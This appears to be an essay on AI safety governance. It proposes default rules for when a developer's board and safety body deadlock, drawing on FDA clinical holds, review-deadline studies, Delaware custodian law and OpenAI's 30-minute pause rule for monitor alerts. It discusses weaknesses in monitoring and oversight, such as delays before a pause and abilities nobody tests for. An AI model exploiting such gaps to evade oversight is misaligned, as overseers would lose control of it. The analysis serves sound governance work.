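An AI developer could divide its decisions in a similar way. Silence might count as consent to a short test in an isolated system, where staff can switch the model off. It should count as refusal when the developer wants to release a model or use it internally with access to the company's code. Otherwise a safety body of part-time members would lose its say over these decisions whenever it missed a meeting.

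Deemed approval also requires a quick way to object. When the FDA wrote its rules on clinical holds, some companies wanted a meeting or phone call with the reviewing official before a hold took effect, and one commenter wanted most holds to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals. The agency explained in *New Drug, Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that it designed the procedure for reviewers who have little time to decide whether a study should begin. If a hold had to wait for an appeal, the trial could start in the meantime.

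Under a rule confirmed in FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999), the agency must reply in writing within 30 days once a company has fully answered the concerns behind a clinical hold, though it can still refuse to lift the hold. A company can't give a full answer unless it knows what the concerns are, so a safety body that blocks a model could have the same duty to list them.

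### Thirty minutes to rule out a breach

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts about likely security breaches, a pause starts without a vote. OpenAI aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. The safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

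Under this rule, the team stops if it is in doubt, including when it is still arguing after half an hour. Nobody has to prove that the model did anything wrong. The monitoring covers all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, as well as all other tool use by Astra. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

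Forlini described the procedure as an immediate pause of the training run. OpenAI itself wrote only that teams are "expected to" pause, but it included evaluations as well as training. The two half-hours could add up to an hour between detection and pause, which is a long time for a model that can attack computer networks. The research team whose work would stop helps judge the alert, and OpenAI's announcement includes no rule for restarting.

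The half-hour limit works because staff can often tell from logs whether an alert is false. They cannot decide that quickly whether a new model needs two months of outside testing. A short deadline is therefore a good way to start a pause, but it doesn't allow enough time to settle the policy dispute behind it.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Longer deadlines can cause trouble too, because people may rush to meet them. The best-known evidence comes from the FDA. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for reviewing their applications. It had six months for drugs that looked like an important advance and 12 months for most others. After 1997, the 12-month deadline became 10 months. The agency had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars.

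*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) first checks whether the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. It uses data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate the chance of approval in each month of review for drugs not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, then became nearly twelve times less likely by the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines.

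They then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. These drugs also prompted more safety alerts. Companies discontinued particular doses or forms of them somewhat more often, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

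The comparison accounted for the disease each drug treated, whether the drug had priority, how many drugs already existed for that disease and how experienced the company was. Carpenter and his coauthors suspect that the rush harmed the last steps of the review, when officials consult outside advisers and write the warnings on the label. They found some evidence that the FDA consulted advisers less often once it had deadlines, and weaker evidence that it consulted them less often for drugs approved just before a deadline. They also accept that getting drugs to patients sooner might have been worth the extra safety problems.

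FDA economists disputed the finding, and the agency pointed out mistakes in an earlier version that Carpenter had published with two other researchers in 2008. He admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but replied that the FDA had missed many as well. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected data showed severe safety problems in 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others. The original figures had been 14 and 3 percent. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 others, so a few misclassified drugs could change the result substantially.

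The later study drew a similar reply from Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli. *Time Enough for Safety* reported that the study contained several clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. Once they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli worked for the FDA, which had a reputation to defend, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong.

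Separate research supports the idea that rushing causes harm. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators approve more drugs just before holidays, at the end of each month and above all in December, and that these drugs are linked to more hospitalizations and deaths. Their American data covered 3,312 applications. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) reports that they found no sign that the December drugs were harder to review. But they attribute the surges to reviewers finishing outstanding work, and official review targets cannot explain a surge before Thanksgiving. Their work therefore doesn't confirm that the 1992 deadlines caused harm.

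The studies give reason for caution about deadlines but don't give a reliable estimate of the harm. The danger seems greatest when reviewers are penalized for being late and nobody will notice a bad approval for years. A developer can avoid recreating those conditions. If the safety body misses a deadline, the model's status should not change, and the members should not lose their fees, seats or vote.

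### Deadlocked directors in Delaware

If a developer writes no rule for ending a deadlock, company law may supply one. Anthropic and OpenAI's corporation are both registered in Delaware, where section 226 of the Delaware Code lets any stockholder ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to appoint a custodian. One ground is that the directors are too divided to take a necessary vote, the stockholders cannot end the division, and the business is suffering or faces irreparable injury as a result. A custodian normally keeps the business running rather than winding it up.

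Appointing a custodian can rescue a company whose board has stopped working. In *Kleinberg v. Aharon*, six directors had deadlocked while their company was close to collapse, and the court granted a request for a custodian. The law firm Morris James notes that a custodian may act as a director and resolve the deadlock. But judges don't always appoint one when directors disagree. Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver* describes a 2022 case in which the court refused because the request did not meet the conditions of section 226.

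The dispute over TransPerfect, a translation company with more than 3,500 employees, shows how slow the procedure can be. Its founders, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, were its only directors, and each in effect controlled half the shares. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Shawe v. Elting* (2017), the trial judge found "mutual hostaging" over acquisitions, hiring, pay and office locations. Elting asked for a custodian in May 2014. That December the Court of Chancery refused to appoint an interim one, although the board was plainly deadlocked (Delaware Litigation, *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company*, 2014).

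The court later appointed a custodian to mediate, without success. After a six-day trial, the judge considered three remedies. Doing nothing would have let the damage continue. A third director to break ties might have had to stay for decades, and the judge thought it unwise for the court to take on "essentially perpetual oversight" of the company. In August 2015 he ordered the custodian to sell the company, which he called a last resort. Shawe responded with lawsuits against Elting, her husband, her advisers and the custodian, among others, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery. Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018) records that the state's Supreme Court upheld the sale on May 3, 2018, almost four years after Elting's request.

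Section 226 fits a dispute over AI safety poorly, even if the court moves faster. It deals with directors who cannot reach the required vote among themselves. In the engineer's case, a majority of the board supports its draft, and the body that refuses to approve it is outside the board. A safety committee that owns no stock also could not apply to the court, though a trust or nonprofit that holds shares might be able to.

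The test of irreparable injury also looks at harm to the business. A stalled model could injure the company badly, while the harm that worries the safety body would fall mostly on other people. A custodian whose job is to continue the business might therefore see a reason to let the model run. A judge in a safety dispute would have to weigh forecasts about a model that has not yet hurt anyone, whereas the judge in TransPerfect could hear from employees who were watching their colleagues leave.

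The judge objected to a tie-breaker because the job would never end. A developer could still use an outside tie-breaker without that problem if the role ended once the outsider had answered one technical question about one model.

### A combined clause

The four defaults have different strengths, so a developer could use each where it works best. Suppose both bodies must approve any change to the following clause. The periods are illustrative.

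| Situation | What applies | If a body never answers | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old policy already covers the model | The old policy | The old policy continues | Both bodies approve new text |
| The model is outside the policy's tested range | The model goes no further than its present stage, but isolated tests continue | The model stays there | Both bodies approve rules for it |
| Either body tightens a rule | The tighter rule, for up to 60 days | The tighter rule lapses on time | That body withdraws it, or both agree on a replacement |
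| Staff have an urgent security fix | Staff install it and tell both bodies the same day | The fix stays in place | Staff complete the usual tests afterwards |

The tested range is the set of abilities for which staff have checked that the policy's safeguards work. If they tested the safeguards on models that could solve up to 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, a model that solves 85 percent is outside the range. A model with an ability that the policy has no test for is also outside the range. The stages are training, internal use and release.

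The limit on a new model has to begin with the test result. If it began with a failed vote, the engineer could start her job during the weeks the two bodies spend reading each other's drafts. For the other parts, a deadlock could begin when one body rejects a draft, or 14 days after it receives one. A body that needs more information could restart the 14 days once, but not several times as Kelsey did.

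A body that tightens a rule or blocks a model would also have to list in writing the evidence that would change its mind. Once the other side supplies that evidence, the body would have 30 days to reply, as the FDA does with clinical holds.

Suppose the board wants a looser threshold for a model already on sale because it thinks the filters against biological weapons block too many honest questions from students. The safety body disagrees. The model is inside the tested range, so the old threshold stays. A policy at 5 on the strictness scale remains at 5, and customers notice no change. If the board is right, students will keep having honest questions refused until it persuades the safety body.

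The safety body could respond by tightening the filters to 7 for 60 days, perhaps just to discourage the board from asking again. To prevent this, the clause could allow tightening only in response to evidence that has appeared since both bodies last approved the rule. It could also bar a second 60-day period based on the same evidence, since otherwise the safety body could keep renewing the restriction without the board's consent. The two bodies might still disagree about whether a change makes a rule stricter.

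The engineer's model is outside the tested range because the old policy has no rule for models that do research. If the model has been trained but not yet used for work, it stays at that stage and she has to wait. Outside testers can start testing it immediately on isolated machines. After two months the board can take their findings to the safety body, which must reply within 30 days but can still refuse. As with any mild pause, the safety body has little reason to agree if the wait is already as strict as it wants.

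The clause works much less well if the company discovers the new ability late. Suppose the engineer's colleagues have been using the model for a month before a test shows that it can do research without help. The model is already at the internal-use stage, so they can keep using it. The safety body can stop them for 60 days, but on day 61 they can start again, with no rule covering that use. This wording would reward a developer for moving models from one stage to the next before testing them properly.

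The clause could instead send such a model back to the last stage where tests had placed it inside the range. That would interrupt people's work, possibly over a minor surprise, but it would give the company a reason to test early. It would not help if the company had already published the model's weights.

In the urgent case, a fault exposes customers' passwords and staff can repair it in a day. Under the clause, they install the repair immediately and run the old policy's 30 days of tests while the repair is in use. If the tests reveal a problem, staff can replace the repair with a better one.

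The exemption needs narrow limits, or an executive could release a more capable model by including a security fix in it. It could cover only changes that fix a known fault or restrict what the model can access. Patches to the software around the model are usually easy to classify, but retraining is harder because teaching the model to refuse one kind of request may change how it behaves elsewhere. A developer might therefore exempt patches and access limits, and require both bodies' consent for a retrained model unless no other repair would work.

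### Who decides that a model is outside the range

The clause's effect depends mainly on whether a model is within the tested range. If it is, the company can proceed under the old policy even if the safety body objects, subject to a possible 60-day restriction. If it isn't, either body can block the model indefinitely. A dispute over the rules may therefore turn into one over whether a model is within the range.

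If executives make the decision, they are also the people who would lose most from a finding. Karnofsky described that pressure at Anthropic. A low standard of proof reduces this pressure a little, because it is easier for a company to admit that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability than to admit that its model has one. OpenAI said it could not rule one out with Astra. But executives can put off admitting even this by waiting for more tests.

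If the safety body decides alone, it can stop almost any model, and could stop even a routine update, because every new model differs from the last in some way. The company's default would then be to pause in almost every case, and the part of the clause that keeps the old policy in force would rarely apply.

Even if both bodies must agree on the classification, they might deadlock over that too, and the clause would need another default. That default would give one of them the final word. The safety body could stop a disputed model by disagreeing if the model counted as outside the range, and the board could let it go ahead by disagreeing if it counted as inside.

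Numerical limits leave less to argue about. The policy could list the highest score on each test at which staff have checked the safeguards, and treat any model that scores higher as outside the range. It should also treat a model that gets full marks as outside the range, as Astra did on one of OpenAI's tests, because nobody can tell from that score how far the model's ability extends. But people still choose the tests and decide how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and a weak attempt could produce a misleadingly low score.

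An outside assessor could settle the cases that remain. Both bodies would have to approve the assessor before any dispute arose, and neither could dismiss the assessor alone. The assessor would decide only whether staff had tested these safeguards on a model this capable, which is a much narrower question than which of two policies is better. As with OpenAI's monitoring alerts, doubt would count in favor of stopping. The model would stay at its present stage until the assessor was satisfied that it was inside the range, even if the assessor's answer was late.

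This arrangement is probably the best available, but a slow or timid assessor could hold up a harmless model for months, and the board could not bypass the decision. The assessor would also depend on the company for access to the model and for most of the test results.

An assessor can't do much about an ability that nobody has thought to test. A model with such an ability would appear to be within the range on every measure in the policy, so the old rules would apply and the engineer could start her job. The model's later behavior might be the first evidence that those rules were the wrong ones.
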